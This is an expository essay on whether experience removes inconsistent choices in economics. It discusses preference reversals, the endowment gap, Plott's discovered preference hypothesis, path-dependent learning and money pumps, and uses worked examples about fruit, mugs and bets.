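# Path-dependence in learning and whether experience removes inconsistent choices

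## Inconsistent choices and the two questions about learning

Economists usually describe what a person wants as a preference ordering, a ranking of the person's options. Since the late 1960s, experimenters have found many patterns of choice that no such ranking can explain. Some economists, including Charles Plott with his "discovered preference hypothesis", hold that these patterns are largely beginners' errors, and that practice, feedback and incentives reveal a consistent ranking that people already had. Experience might instead create a ranking where none existed, create different rankings in people with different pasts, or leave the inconsistencies as they were. This dispute in decision theory and experimental economics concerns how people learn as much as what they want.

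### Orderings and cycles

A preference ordering is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. Someone who chooses an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear, and an apple over a pear has made choices that fit the ordering apple, orange, pear.

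The economist Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, describes a man called Tom who chooses the apple over the orange and the orange over the pear, but the pear over the apple. No ranking of the three fruits fits all three choices, because Tom would have to choose the top-ranked fruit over both of the others, and he rejects each fruit once.

None of Tom's choices is odd by itself. They are inconsistent only in combination, so an observer needs to see all three to notice the problem. (Three pairwise choices among three fruits can come out in eight ways, of which six match an ordering and two are cycles like Tom's.) Sugden says the same of anomalies in general, that in many cases the supposed irrationality is "not visible in any single decision". This matters for learning because feedback tends to arrive one choice at a time. Tom may find out that a pear was mealy or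 that a bet lost, but neither tells him that today's choice conflicts with one he made last month.

Redescribing the options can remove Tom's cycle, if "the pear when the alternative is an apple" counts as a different thing from "the pear when the alternative is an orange". Any behaviour passes the test of consistency if the options are described finely enough. Sugden argues that a redescription needs a reason, from Tom's own point of view, why the value of a fruit should depend on the alternative. A guest who would take an apple from a full bowl but leaves the last one has such a reason, because taking the last one is rude and she cares about that. Without such a reason, the cycle remains. An inconsistency, or anomaly, is therefore a pattern of choices or valuations that no single preference ordering over the options, as ordinarily described, could produce.

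### Preference reversal and the WTA/WTP gap

Much of the experimental work on learning concerns two anomalies. One is preference reversal: a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher money value on the bet they rejected. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce it. Each pair had a P bet, with a high chance of a small prize, and a $ bet, with a low chance of a large one. In one pair, the P bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the $ bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets pay almost the same amount, $3.95 and $3.94.

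Suppose a woman chooses the P bet over the $ bet. An experimenter then asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, and she answers $3.80 for the P bet and $6 for the $ bet. If these prices reflect how much she values each bet, she values the $ bet more, even though she chose the P bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic offered 173 students six such pairs, with imaginary stakes. Of these students, 127 (73 per cent) later asked a higher price for the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83 per cent of the students never made it. The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose. Their ratings were as high when they reversed as when they were consistent, which is evidence against the idea that they were nearly indifferent and answering carelessly.

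Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downwards, whereas choosing offers no such starting point. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, later traced the effect chiefly to a failure of "procedure invariance", the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should yield the same ranking, and above all to overpricing of the $ bets. They concluded that intransitive preferences could not adequately account for it. On that account, the woman's problem differs from Tom's. She may have a transitive ranking when she chooses and a transitive ranking when she names prices, but the two rankings are not the same.

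The other anomaly is the WTA/WTP gap, the amount by which the least a person would accept to give up a good (willingness to accept) exceeds the most they would pay to get it (willingness to pay). In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave goods such as coffee mugs to a random half of their participants and then opened a market. In one of the mug markets, the median selling price was $5.75, more than double the median buying price. Because the mugs were assigned at random, the gap is unlikely to have arisen because the owners already liked mugs more.

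Some gap between the most a person would pay for a mug and the least they would sell it for is compatible with an ordinary preference ordering, since a person who already owns the mug is richer by one mug and can hold out for a little more. But the size of the gap needs explaining. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, judge that the gaps in a long run of experiments and surveys are larger than standard theory can credibly account for. A man who would pay at most $3 for a mug but would not sell it for less than $6 will, at a price of $4, keep the mug if he has it and keep his money if he does not. Whether he ends up with the mug or the $4 therefore depends on which he started with.

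### Noise and direction

People also contradict themselves for no discernible reason. Summarising earlier experiments, Sugden reports that when people face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes, they answer differently the second time in roughly 25 per cent of cases.

That much noise can produce a cycle even in someone whose preferences are consistent. Suppose a person has an ordering (apple, orange, pear) but slips in any one choice with probability e. Two answers to the same question differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 0.25 makes e about 0.15. If this person sees each of the three fruit pairs once, a cycle appears if the only slip is on apple against pear, with probability e(1 − e)², or if the slips fall on both of the other pairs and not on that one, with probability e²(1 − e). These add up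 to e(1 − e), so someone with a flawless ordering and an ordinary amount of noise would produce a cycle like Tom's one time in eight. The model is crude, since people surely slip more often between options they like about equally, but it shows why experimenters do not draw strong conclusions from isolated cycles.

Noise of this kind cannot explain inconsistencies that run mostly in one direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic compared their data with a "null model" in which each person truly prefers one bet of the pair but errs at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If the two rates are equal, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the experiment with 173 students, 42.5 per cent of the responses combined a choice of the P bet with a higher price for the $ bet, and 3.1 per cent showed the opposite reversal. Unequal rates do not explain the results either. Errors that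 occur less than half the time can shrink a majority but not reverse it, so most choices and most prices should favour the same bet. But in a smaller experiment with 14 students playing for real money, 57 per cent of the choices favoured the P bet while 70 per cent of the prices favoured the $ bet.

An anomaly can seem to fade by becoming less frequent or by becoming less lopsided in direction. Loomes and colleagues stress that if experience corrects errors, inconsistencies should become less frequent, not just less lopsided. Lichtenstein and Slovic's figures show that one measure can change much more than the other. In another of their experiments, with different students and a larger set of bets, people named buying prices instead of selling prices. The predicted reversals made up 27.1 per cent of responses, and the opposite ones 12.7 per cent. Most of the asymmetry found in the selling-price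 experiment was gone, but the total share of inconsistent responses had only fallen from 45.6 to 39.8 per cent.

### The two questions

Whether experience makes choices consistent and whether learners with different histories reach the same ordering are separate questions. They are easy to confuse because, in the most familiar picture of learning, the answer to both is yes: people start out muddled, and practice uncovers an ordering that was already there. Four invented learners show that either answer to one question can go with either answer to the other.

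| | Other early experience would have led to the same place | Other early experience would have led somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| **Choices become consistent** | Ana samples apples, oranges and pears for months. Whichever she tried first, she ends with the ordering apple, orange, pear. | Ben makes a favourite of the first fruit he is offered and ranks the rest by how much they resemble it. He ends with an ordering, but another first fruit would have left him with another ordering. |
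| **Choices stay inconsistent** | Carla asks twice as much for a mug as she would pay for it. Years of buying and selling, in whatever order, leave her there. | Dev repeats whatever he first picked from each pair of fruits. His first picks happened to form Tom's cycle, so he keeps the cycle. Other first picks would have fixed a different pattern. |

People differ in taste to begin with, so if two learners end with different orderings, their histories may not be the reason. Isolating the effect of history would require comparing a learner with that same learner given a different early experience. Nobody can observe both, so researchers usually assign the early experience at random and compare the groups.

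Plott's hypothesis requires learners like Ana. Ben is a problem for it because he and Ana both pass every test for cycles and will continue to, so an experimenter who checks only for consistency cannot tell them apart. The experimenter has to vary the accident to find out that Ben's ordering came from it. Ana's case does not quite settle the matter either, because months of eating fruit may have created the same taste in her whatever route she took, rather than revealing a taste she already had.

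Consistent choices can also rest on a false belief, because completeness and transitivity concern how choices fit with one another. A forager who ranks three wild mushrooms strictly by flavour has a complete and transitive ordering, even if the one at the top is slowly damaging his liver. When he finds out, he moves to another consistent ordering, so his choices become better informed without becoming more consistent.

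### Lasting history and slow convergence

A learning process is path-dependent if its long-run result depends on the order or content of early experience. The emphasis falls on the long run. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, writes a process as xₜ₊₁ = Gₜ(hₜ), where hₜ is the history up to time t and Gₜ is the rule, possibly a random one, that turns this history into the next outcome. In almost any learning process yesterday's experience affects today's choice. Page calls this outcome dependence, and it is a weak property. Under equilibrium dependence, the long-run distribution of outcomes itself varies with the past, and path-dependence in a learner's preferences is a case of this. (Page keeps the word "path-dependent" for processes in which the order of events can matter, and has a separate, joking term, "phat-dependent", for those in which only their content does. Either kind of history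 can have a lasting effect.)

History can change the next outcome without changing the long-run outcome, as two urns show. Each starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball, and in each period someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. In the Polya urn they also add a ball of the same colour as the one drawn, and in Page's Balancing urn they add one of the opposite colour. If the first three draws are all maroon, the Polya urn holds four maroon balls and one brown, so the next draw is maroon with probability 80 per cent. In the Balancing urn the probability is 20 per cent. The early draws have changed the next outcome in both urns. But the Balancing urn always drifts back towards equal numbers, because the more common colour is drawn more often and each draw adds a ball of the other colour. The Polya urn can settle at any proportion, which depends mostly on the early draws. A person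 who likes a fruit more each time they eat it resembles the Polya urn, and one who tires of whatever they ate last resembles the Balancing urn.

Page also states the conditions under which history has no lasting effect. By the Ergodic Theorem, a process has the same long-run distribution wherever it began if it has a finite number of states, the rule for moving between them never changes, and it can get from any state to any other. History can therefore have a lasting effect only if at least one of these conditions fails. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, describes the simplest failure, a process with two or more absorbing states, which it never leaves once it has entered them. For a learner, these are resting points, meaning states of belief, valuation or habit that further experience of the same kind no longer changes. If the learner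 could still reach either of two resting points, chance determines which one the learner reaches. David adds that none of this implies inefficiency, so Ben's ordering may serve him as well as any other he could have ended with.

The theorem puts no limit, though, on how long a process takes to reach equilibrium. Imagine a man who eats the same fruit every day out of habit, either apples or pears, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of switching to the other. He meets all three conditions. After ten years, the chance that he is eating the fruit he began with is one half, to within a tenth of a percentage point. After thirty days it is 97 per cent, and an experimenter who had watched him for that long could hardly tell him from a man who never switches. Page similarly remarks that processes with very many states may take so long to reach equilibrium that the equilibrium becomes "a meaningless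 prediction". Experiments on learning seldom run long enough to rule out such slow convergence, so a difference between groups at the end of a session shows that the effect of history has lasted that long, but not whether it is permanent.

### Kinds of experience

"Experience" covers several different things, and they tell the learner different things.

- Repetition without feedback. The person faces the same choice again and learns nothing new about the options, but has another chance to think. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 14 real-money students went through each choice and each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, before they played any of the bets that counted. Even so, 32 per cent of their final responses were reversals in the predicted direction, against 5 per cent in the other.

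- Feedback on outcomes. The person sees how the bet came out, or how much money a decision earned. With a $ bet this can take many rounds to teach much, since a run of losses is what one would expect most of the time.

- Market prices. The person bids to buy or asks to sell, then learns the price and whether a trade went through. This reveals what other people would pay or accept. It need not carry any information about what the good is worth to the bidder.

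- Losses to an exploiter. Someone spots the inconsistency and trades against it, leaving the person with the goods they started with and less money. Here, unusually, the feedback concerns the clash between choices.

- Consumption. The person eats the fruit or uses the mug. They may find out how much they like it, or they may come to like it more or less than they did, and from the outside the two are hard to tell apart.

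Loomes and colleagues distinguish repeated markets from exploitation and repeated consumption because each provides different feedback. The effect of one kind of experience need not carry over to another kind, or even from one anomaly to another. In their repeated auctions, the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay shrank with practice, but preference reversal did not decrease.

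## The argument that experience brings out consistent preferences

Plott set out the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He starts by distinguishing psychology, which studies thought itself, from economics, which studies choices as they appear in markets, committees and other organisations. He argues that biases can sway people when a task is unfamiliar, but that with enough practice and a strong enough incentive, they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect stable underlying preferences. On this view, people discover their attitude to risk, for instance, much as they discover facts about their surroundings. Plott adds a last stage in which people also begin to allow for the rationality of others, but that matters more for games and markets than for whether one person's choices are consistent.

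If Plott is right, most of psychologists' findings about biased choice concern beginners. Rational-choice models would then describe the choices people move towards as they gain experience, and psychology would explain why they don't make those choices at first.

In *Why experiment in economics?*, Binmore (1999) argued that an experiment should be trusted as a test of economic theory only if the task is reasonably simple, the incentives are adequate, and there is enough time for trial and error. These conditions would rule out much of the early evidence. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 students had no money at stake. Another 14 did, but they played their bets only after giving their answers, so they could not learn from the results.

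The same conditions limit where the theory applies outside the laboratory. Buying the week's groceries meets all three. Choosing a pension involves high stakes, but the choice is complicated and most people make it only once or twice. An economist who dismisses a laboratory anomaly on Binmore's grounds therefore should not assume consistent preferences in the pension market.

### The concession in *Prospect Theory*

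Kahneman and Tversky had conceded something similar in *Prospect Theory* (1979), a paper otherwise devoted to evidence against expected utility theory. In expected utility theory, a person ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. They proposed that people instead value gains and losses from a starting point, and weight them by "decision weights" that differ from the stated probabilities. They granted that such people would sometimes have intransitive preferences or prefer an option that is plainly worse, consequences they called "normatively unacceptable". They wrote that people normally correct such anomalies when they notice them, and expected the anomalies to occur where people have no opportunity to notice them.

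Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, reads this short passage as claiming that people want to obey the rules of rational choice and that they correct any preference they notice breaking those rules. Kahneman and Tversky gave no evidence for either claim. Sugden suspects that they were satisfying a referee, or had decided to take on one dispute at a time. Many defenders of expected utility theory later used essentially the same argument, adding that people do get the chance to notice and correct such preferences in the decisions that matter most for economics.

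Some anomalies look self-correcting. Suppose a woman treats every 10 per cent chance as though it were 15 per cent. Someone offers her a lottery with ten equally likely prizes, from $90 to $99 in one-dollar steps. Counting each prize at 15 per cent, she values the lottery at about $142, and so prefers it to a certain $100. Once a friend points out that every prize is below $100, she will surely take the $100, which is the only sensible correction.

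Other anomalies can be corrected in more than one way. One is the Allais paradox. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) uses a version from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man first chooses between a certain $500,000 and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He then chooses between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first case and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second.

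No set of utilities fits both choices. Let u be the utility of each prize, with u(0) = 0. Preferring the certain $500,000 means that

u(500,000) > 0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.89 u(500,000).

Subtracting 0.89 u(500,000) from both sides gives 0.11 u(500,000) > 0.10 u(2,500,000), so he should prefer the 11 per cent chance of $500,000 in the second case. If he notices the conflict and wants to remove it, he can change either choice and satisfy expected utility theory. Kahneman and Tversky's remark that people correct their anomalies doesn't specify which choice they change.

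### Five premises

The argument that experience brings out an underlying preference needs five premises:

1. Inconsistent choices cost the chooser something.
2. The cost reaches the chooser as feedback.
3. The chooser responds by changing the behaviour responsible.
4. The changes stop only when the choices are consistent.
5. The chooser already had the preference on which the choices settle.

Inconsistent choices can lose people very little money. With the P bet and $ bet described earlier, picking the "wrong" one costs about a cent on average. The losses grow if someone trades against the inconsistency, as in a money pump, but most people rarely face such a trader. Losses other than money are also harder to identify. Saying that Tom loses by going home with a fruit he likes less assumes that he already likes one fruit less, and whether he has any such ranking is the point in dispute.

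People can also fail to notice what a mistake costs them. In some retail energy markets, rival suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and Infante and colleagues cite evidence that customers often fail to pick the cheapest. A household sees its own bill but not what another supplier would have charged. Missed trades are similarly hard to notice. If a woman turns down $5 for a mug she would not have paid $4 to buy, she still has the mug, and nothing about it reminds her of the inconsistency.

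Even a visible loss may not change the behaviour that caused it. Someone who keeps losing money because his buying and selling prices are inconsistent may decide that the market is rigged and stop trading, which ends the losses but leaves his valuations unchanged. Or he may blame the wrong choice, for instance by giving up a good bet after an unlucky draw.

Change may also stop early, because people lose less by keeping an inconsistency as it shrinks. Someone who starts out asking $6 for a mug and offering $3 may get as far as asking $4.60 and offering $4.40, and then stop because the rare missed trade is not worth thinking about. Or change may replace one inconsistency with another. If Tom gets fed up and reverses all three of his choices at once, he has a new cycle running the other way.

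The premise that the preference already existed is false if the person had no ranking of the options. The person might also have had two rankings, perhaps one for choosing between bets and another for pricing them. Experience could then bring out either one, and either result could fairly be called "discovery".

Suppose, though, that the first four premises all hold for Tom, whose choices among apple, orange and pear form a cycle. The cycle costs him money, he sees this, and he keeps changing his choices until they are consistent, which he can achieve by reversing any one of them.

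| Choice Tom reverses | Ordering he ends with |
|---|---|
| Apple over orange | Orange, pear, apple |
| Orange over pear | Pear, apple, orange |
| Pear over apple | Apple, orange, pear |

Across the possible orderings, each fruit comes top once and bottom once. The losses stop whichever choice he reverses, so the feedback doesn't favour one ordering over another. If he reverses the last choice he made before noticing the loss, his final ordering depends on the order in which the trades came. The first four premises therefore support consistency, but they allow which consistent ordering he ends up with to be path-dependent.

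If Tom liked apples best and pears least all along, the other two corrections would leave him eating fruit he likes less, and further experience would presumably lead him to abandon them. His history would then affect how long he takes to reach his ordering, but not which ordering he reaches. Only the last of the five premises gives this result, but it doesn't make his choices consistent by itself, since he might have an ordering and never act on it.

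People can also converge on the same choice without any underlying preference of the kind Plott had in mind, if the options have an objective order. Energy customers who compare bills for long enough should all end up on the cheapest tariff, whichever one they started on, because almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. We can infer little from this about choices between mugs or fruit, which have no such order.

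### Kahneman's reply and the "true self"

Kahneman's comment on Plott appeared in the same 1996 volume. By then he seemed to have little sympathy left for the argument of his own 1979 passage. Sugden reports that Kahneman complained that Plott assumed people were rational whatever they did, by treating their rationality as latent whenever their behaviour did not show it. Someone who studied eyesight this way would take accurate perception for granted and look for psychological explanations only of illusions. But accurate perception also needs explaining, and illusions help to explain it. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, so any explanation of how they judge distance correctly has to include that cue.

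When practice makes a trader's bids more consistent, she may have learned what the goods are worth to her, or she may have begun to copy the market price. Only in the first case would she have discovered her own preferences. An economist who thinks consistent bids need no explanation will not try to find out which happened.

Bruni and Sugden (2007), in *The road not taken*, compare the discovered preference defence with the arguments of Vilfredo Pareto, who rebuilt the theory of choice at the start of the twentieth century as a science independent of psychology. Like defenders of discovered preference, Pareto had to say which choices his theory covered and why preferences should be consistent and stable within that domain.

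Sugden argues in *Disengaging liberalism from rationality* that Kahneman's comparison with eyesight can mislead. If two lines look unequal, a ruler can settle which is longer, so the illusion is plainly an error, but there is no comparable way to check a preference. In a classroom experiment by Jack Knetsch, 89 per cent of the participants who received a mug declined to swap it for a chocolate bar, and 90 per cent of those who received the chocolate declined to swap it for a mug. Many of them would evidently have preferred whichever they were given. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, may explain why, but it does not show which item any of them "really" preferred.

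In February 2015 Sugden sent Kahneman the paper he had written with Infante and Lecouteux. He expected Kahneman to approve, because the paper criticised other economists for assuming latent rationality, but Kahneman disagreed with it. Kahneman replied that people often feel their choices express their "true self" better when they are calm and have time to reflect, or when they look at a problem broadly. Someone who saves nothing may feel that their true self wants to save.

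Kahneman's main example was an informal study that asked people whether they would buy another theatre ticket if they had lost theirs, and whether they would buy a ticket if they had instead lost the same amount in cash. People who answered the lost-ticket question first often said no to it and then yes to the lost-cash question, while those who answered the lost-cash question first said yes to both. Kahneman inferred that people regarded the lost-cash answer as the truer one.

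Both orders ended in "buy", as we would expect if people had an underlying preference. But the people who started with the lost ticket may have answered each question as they would have answered it alone. Kahneman would have had to ask them about the ticket again to find out whether they had changed their minds about it.

Kahneman also gave a case where he thought the true self has no answer. People choose differently between public health programmes depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost. He wrote that people are "dumbfounded" when confronted with their two answers, and that neither answer seems more genuine to them.

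Sugden answered that Kahneman was still attributing latent preferences to people, though one problem at a time. Whether people have stable views about which setting brings out their true selves is an empirical question, and Sugden doubted that they consistently identify with their cooler moments. The two found some common ground when Kahneman accepted that the latent preferences he had in mind were not rational in the classic sense, "only less unreasonable than some alternatives". Sugden reads this as a withdrawal of the 1979 concession. In Kahneman's view, the fifth premise holds only in part, because people already have a preference between their own conflicting answers for some choices, but for others there is no preference to discover.

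### Considered preferences

Defenders of the hypothesis need what Sugden had earlier called considered preferences. A person's preferences are considered if they are coherent when the options are sensibly described and stable under experience and reflection. In Sugden's example, at ten in the morning Jane strongly prefers pasta to chicken for dinner, and at half past ten she strongly prefers chicken. Unless she can say why half an hour should matter, neither preference counts as considered.

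Sugden points out that nothing guarantees that people have considered preferences about most things that matter to them. Anyone capable of choosing must have some attitude to the options, but that attitude need not be transitive or stable. Whether most people have considered preferences for most choices of economic importance is an empirical question, and Plott proposed an answer to it when he suggested that practice reveals such preferences.

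However, considered preferences need not exist before the experience that tests them. Ben, from the first section, based a steady ranking of fruit on the first one he was offered. If he would also keep this ranking after learning where it came from, it meets Sugden's definition. Evidence that practised choosers have considered preferences would support the first four premises but would not settle the fifth.

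### The defenders' answer

People clearly do sometimes discover what they like. *Preference Discovery*, a working paper by economists who model the process, gives the example of one of its own authors, who expected to dislike celeriac but liked it when she tried it. The paper presents this as a discovery, and it is hard to describe it otherwise. She was not just confirming a belief, because she had expected the opposite. If she liked it at the first mouthful, habit could not have created the liking either. Anyone who holds that experience always constructs preferences has to account for such cases.

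Defenders can also meet Kahneman's demand for a psychological explanation by pointing to an ordinary mechanism, in which people suffer losses, get feedback and adjust. A trader need not be a latent reasoner to stop doing something that keeps losing her money. If the mechanism works, it explains consistent behaviour much as blur and other cues explain accurate judgements of distance. It does not explain the existence of an earlier preference.

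Defenders may not need the earlier preference. An economist who wants to predict how experienced traders will respond to a tax needs them to have consistent preferences now, wherever those preferences came from. Plott made a similar defence of rational choice theory in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*. He accepted that direct tests can reject the theory, but argued that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. It appears in successful models of bidding, speculation and signalling, and economists have used it to design new institutions that solved specific problems.

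This is a strong case for using the theory, but it gives up the claim that people have these preferences before they gain experience in the market. Economists can have good reasons to use a model even if people don't have the preferences it describes. Giving up that claim also limits prediction. If traders' orderings depend on the prices they met first, an economist who measures demand in one market cannot assume that similar people would show the same demand in a market with a different price history.

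Scholars also disagree about what the evidence shows. In 2005 Sugden called it mixed, since some anomalies fade with experience and others are much more robust. In the later essay on liberalism he writes that the appeal to experience became "less and less tenable" as violations turned up among people with significant incentives and ample opportunity to learn. Ferreira and Gravel (2024) still describe the evidence as mixed in *Revealing preference discovery*, and cite several experiments in which choices moved towards the standards of rational choice.

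### How much experience is enough?

Some of this disagreement arises because neither Plott nor Binmore said how much experience people need. If people still choose inconsistently after ten rounds, a defender can say they needed twenty. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, observe that the hypothesis appears to insulate expected utility theory from contrary evidence, and they look for experimental designs that would test it fairly.

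Ferreira and Gravel work out exactly which sequences of choices fit preference discovery. In their simplest model, a person learns how much they like an option by choosing it once. From a given menu, they may pick any option they have never tried. If they pick one they have tried, it must be the best of the tried options on the menu, according to one fixed ordering.

Two travellers who are new to Indian food show what the model rules out. Each orders four meals.

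| Meal | First traveller | Second traveller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paneer over dahl and dosa | Paneer over dosa |
| 2 | Dahl over paneer | Dahl over dosa |
| 3 | Paneer over dosa | Paneer over dahl and dosa |
| 4 | Dahl over dosa | Dahl over paneer |

The travellers make the same four choices in a different order. If we ignore the order, both look inconsistent, since each chooses paneer when dahl is available and dahl when paneer is available. But the first traveller makes those two choices while still sampling. After trying both dishes, she never has to choose between them again, so her choices fit the model. The second traveller has tried both dishes by the end of the second meal, yet he picks paneer over dahl at the third and dahl over paneer at the fourth. A process of discovery that finishes after one taste of each dish cannot explain those last two choices.

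Ferreira and Gravel prove that the general test is about as simple. It uses only the choices where the person picks something they have already tried. Each of these choices counts as a preference for that option over the other tried options on the menu. The sequence fits the model if and only if these preferences never form a loop.

The test becomes stricter if the theory also specifies what the person expects at the start, because it then rules out more behaviour. A third traveller has read about the food and ranks the dishes before tasting them. She may move a dish up or down when she first tastes it, but has no reason to move it at any other time. She picks paneer over dahl twice, then dahl over dosa, then dosa over paneer. The simplest model allows these choices because she never chooses between two dishes she has tried, but a model with a prior ranking does not. At the second meal she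 preferred paneer, which she had tasted, to untasted dahl. At the third she preferred untasted dahl to untasted dosa. She should therefore prefer paneer to untasted dosa, but at the fourth meal she chose the dosa.

Whether choices fit the theory depends, though, on how many tries discovery takes. If it takes two tastes to get to know a dish, the second traveller's choices now fit, because he had eaten paneer only once before his third meal and dahl only once before his fourth, so he was still sampling both times. Any sequence of choices can be made to fit by assuming that discovery takes enough tries. In a sequence of thirty choices, nobody has chosen anything thirty times before the last choice, so if discovery takes thirty tries, no behaviour in the sequence could count against the theory. Ferreira and Gravel conclude that the theory is refutable only if the number is fairly small. They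 suggest computing, for a given person, the smallest number of tries that would make their choices fit.

An experimenter can therefore test the hypothesis by fixing the number of practice rounds in advance. A looser test is whether inconsistencies become steadily less common with practice. If their rate levels off well above zero, a defender of the hypothesis can still ask for more rounds, but has to explain why those would help when the most recent ones did not.

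Neither procedure tests whether the preference existed beforehand. Ben would pass Ferreira and Gravel's test, since he always chooses by the same ranking once he has tried the fruits. Their model describes people who choose as if they were discovering a preference, but people who are forming one can choose in the same way. To distinguish discovering a preference from forming one, an experimenter would have to randomize the order of the menus.

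### Preferences as a standard of welfare

Economists use preferences both to predict what people will do and to judge what is good for them. If Tom has a complete and transitive ordering, an economist can say that a policy makes him better off if it gets him something he ranks higher. If his choices among three fruits form a cycle, each fruit counts as better for him than one alternative and worse than the other, so the economist can't use his preferences to judge which is best for him.

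A common response is to treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them, and use that as the standard. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this "preference purification". It is closely related to Plott's hypothesis, since both require a consistent preference underneath the errors, but Plott relied on practice to remove the errors, whereas here an economist removes them by calculation. Infante and colleagues argue that this amounts to picturing a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists who reason this way describe the psychology of the shell in detail but say nothing about that of the agent inside.

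It is hard to say which of two inconsistent choices was the mistake. In one of the mug experiments by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, people who had received a mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when deciding whether to sell it back, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with a mug or with money, so the difference seems irrational, but the sellers' figure could be too high or the choosers' too low. Infante and colleagues give a similar example from a field experiment in which workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The time of day is a poor reason for wanting a different snack next week, but that does not show that workers who chose a Mars bar should have chosen an apple.

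Infante and colleagues accept that purification is reasonable for the energy tariffs, where they can safely assume that customers would rather pay less for the same supply. Economists mostly disagree about cases where no such assumption is safe. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discuss a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is displayed prominently. They say that these customers lack well-formed preferences, but they also want the cafeteria's director to arrange the food to make people better off "as judged by themselves". If the customers have no settled judgement apart from the display, the director cannot use their judgement to decide how to arrange the food.

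Path-dependence makes her position even odder. Suppose experience does make people consistent and that, like Ben, they build their tastes on what they meet first. After a year, a director's customers may steadily prefer fruit if she put fruit at the front, or cake if she put cake there. Either way, they would endorse their own cafeteria. Satisfying people's considered preferences is a usable standard when those preferences are already fixed, but the director cannot use it to decide which preferences to bring about.

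Sugden prefers a standard that does not depend on considered preferences. He describes going into a shop on a hot day to buy a newspaper and noticing a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He normally dislikes sweet drinks, but he is thirsty and unsure whether he wants one. He buys one, though he might not have if the cans had been on a lower shelf. He still values having been able to buy it, and this attitude, unlike his wish for the drink, is stable when he reflects on it. On this view, markets are good for people because they let people get what they want when they want it, even if those wants are unsettled.

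Governments, however, also need to know what people would pay for things that no shop sells, such as a cleaner river, and they often use surveys to find out. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, consider what the hypothesis would mean for these surveys. If the anomalies in people's answers are errors that disappear with experience, a survey designer could let respondents practise first and use their later answers. But if practice helps to create the values people report, the designer's choice of practice tasks partly determines the value the survey finds for the river.

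## Learning from being exploited

A survey designer could give respondents harsh practice before they value a river by trading against every inconsistency they show. In such a series of trades, called a money pump, the person finds each trade acceptable but ends up with what they started with and less money. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) trace the standard version to an example that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955.

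Tom chooses an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear and a pear over an apple, which makes him easy to exploit. Suppose he has an apple, and a trader offers him a pear in exchange for the apple and 20 cents. Tom accepts because he prefers the pear. He then trades the pear for an orange and the orange for an apple, paying another 20 cents each time. He has an apple again but is 60 cents poorer, and if nothing changes, the trader can repeat the same trades.

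Tom could avoid being exploited by refusing to pay for any swap, however small the fee. But Gustafsson (2022) holds in *Money-Pump Arguments* that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so should give up at least a tiny amount to get it.

### What a victim can learn from the loss

Unlike a lost bet, which may just be bad luck, Tom's loss followed from his own choices. If he retraces the swaps, he can work out that he will keep losing money as long as he pays to act on all three choices, but not which one to give up. This is because each swap cost him the same and got him the fruit he preferred of the two.

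Tom can break the cycle by reversing any one choice, perhaps the one that led to the swap he most regrets. His new ordering then depends on that swap and on which fruit he had when he met the trader.

| Tom starts with | He regrets the first swap | He regrets the second swap | He regrets the third swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apple | Apple, orange, pear | Pear, apple, orange | Orange, pear, apple |
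| An orange | Orange, pear, apple | Apple, orange, pear | Pear, apple, orange |
| A pear | Pear, apple, orange | Orange, pear, apple | Apple, orange, pear |

Tom ends up ranking the fruit he started with at the top if he always blames the first swap, and at the bottom if he always blames the last. He may still pay for a swap or two afterwards. For example, if he ranks orange, pear, apple and is still holding the apple, he will pay for a pear and then for an orange, but he will stop there because he likes the orange best. The trader can no longer pump him under any of these orderings, so no further loss of this kind will lead him to change his ranking.

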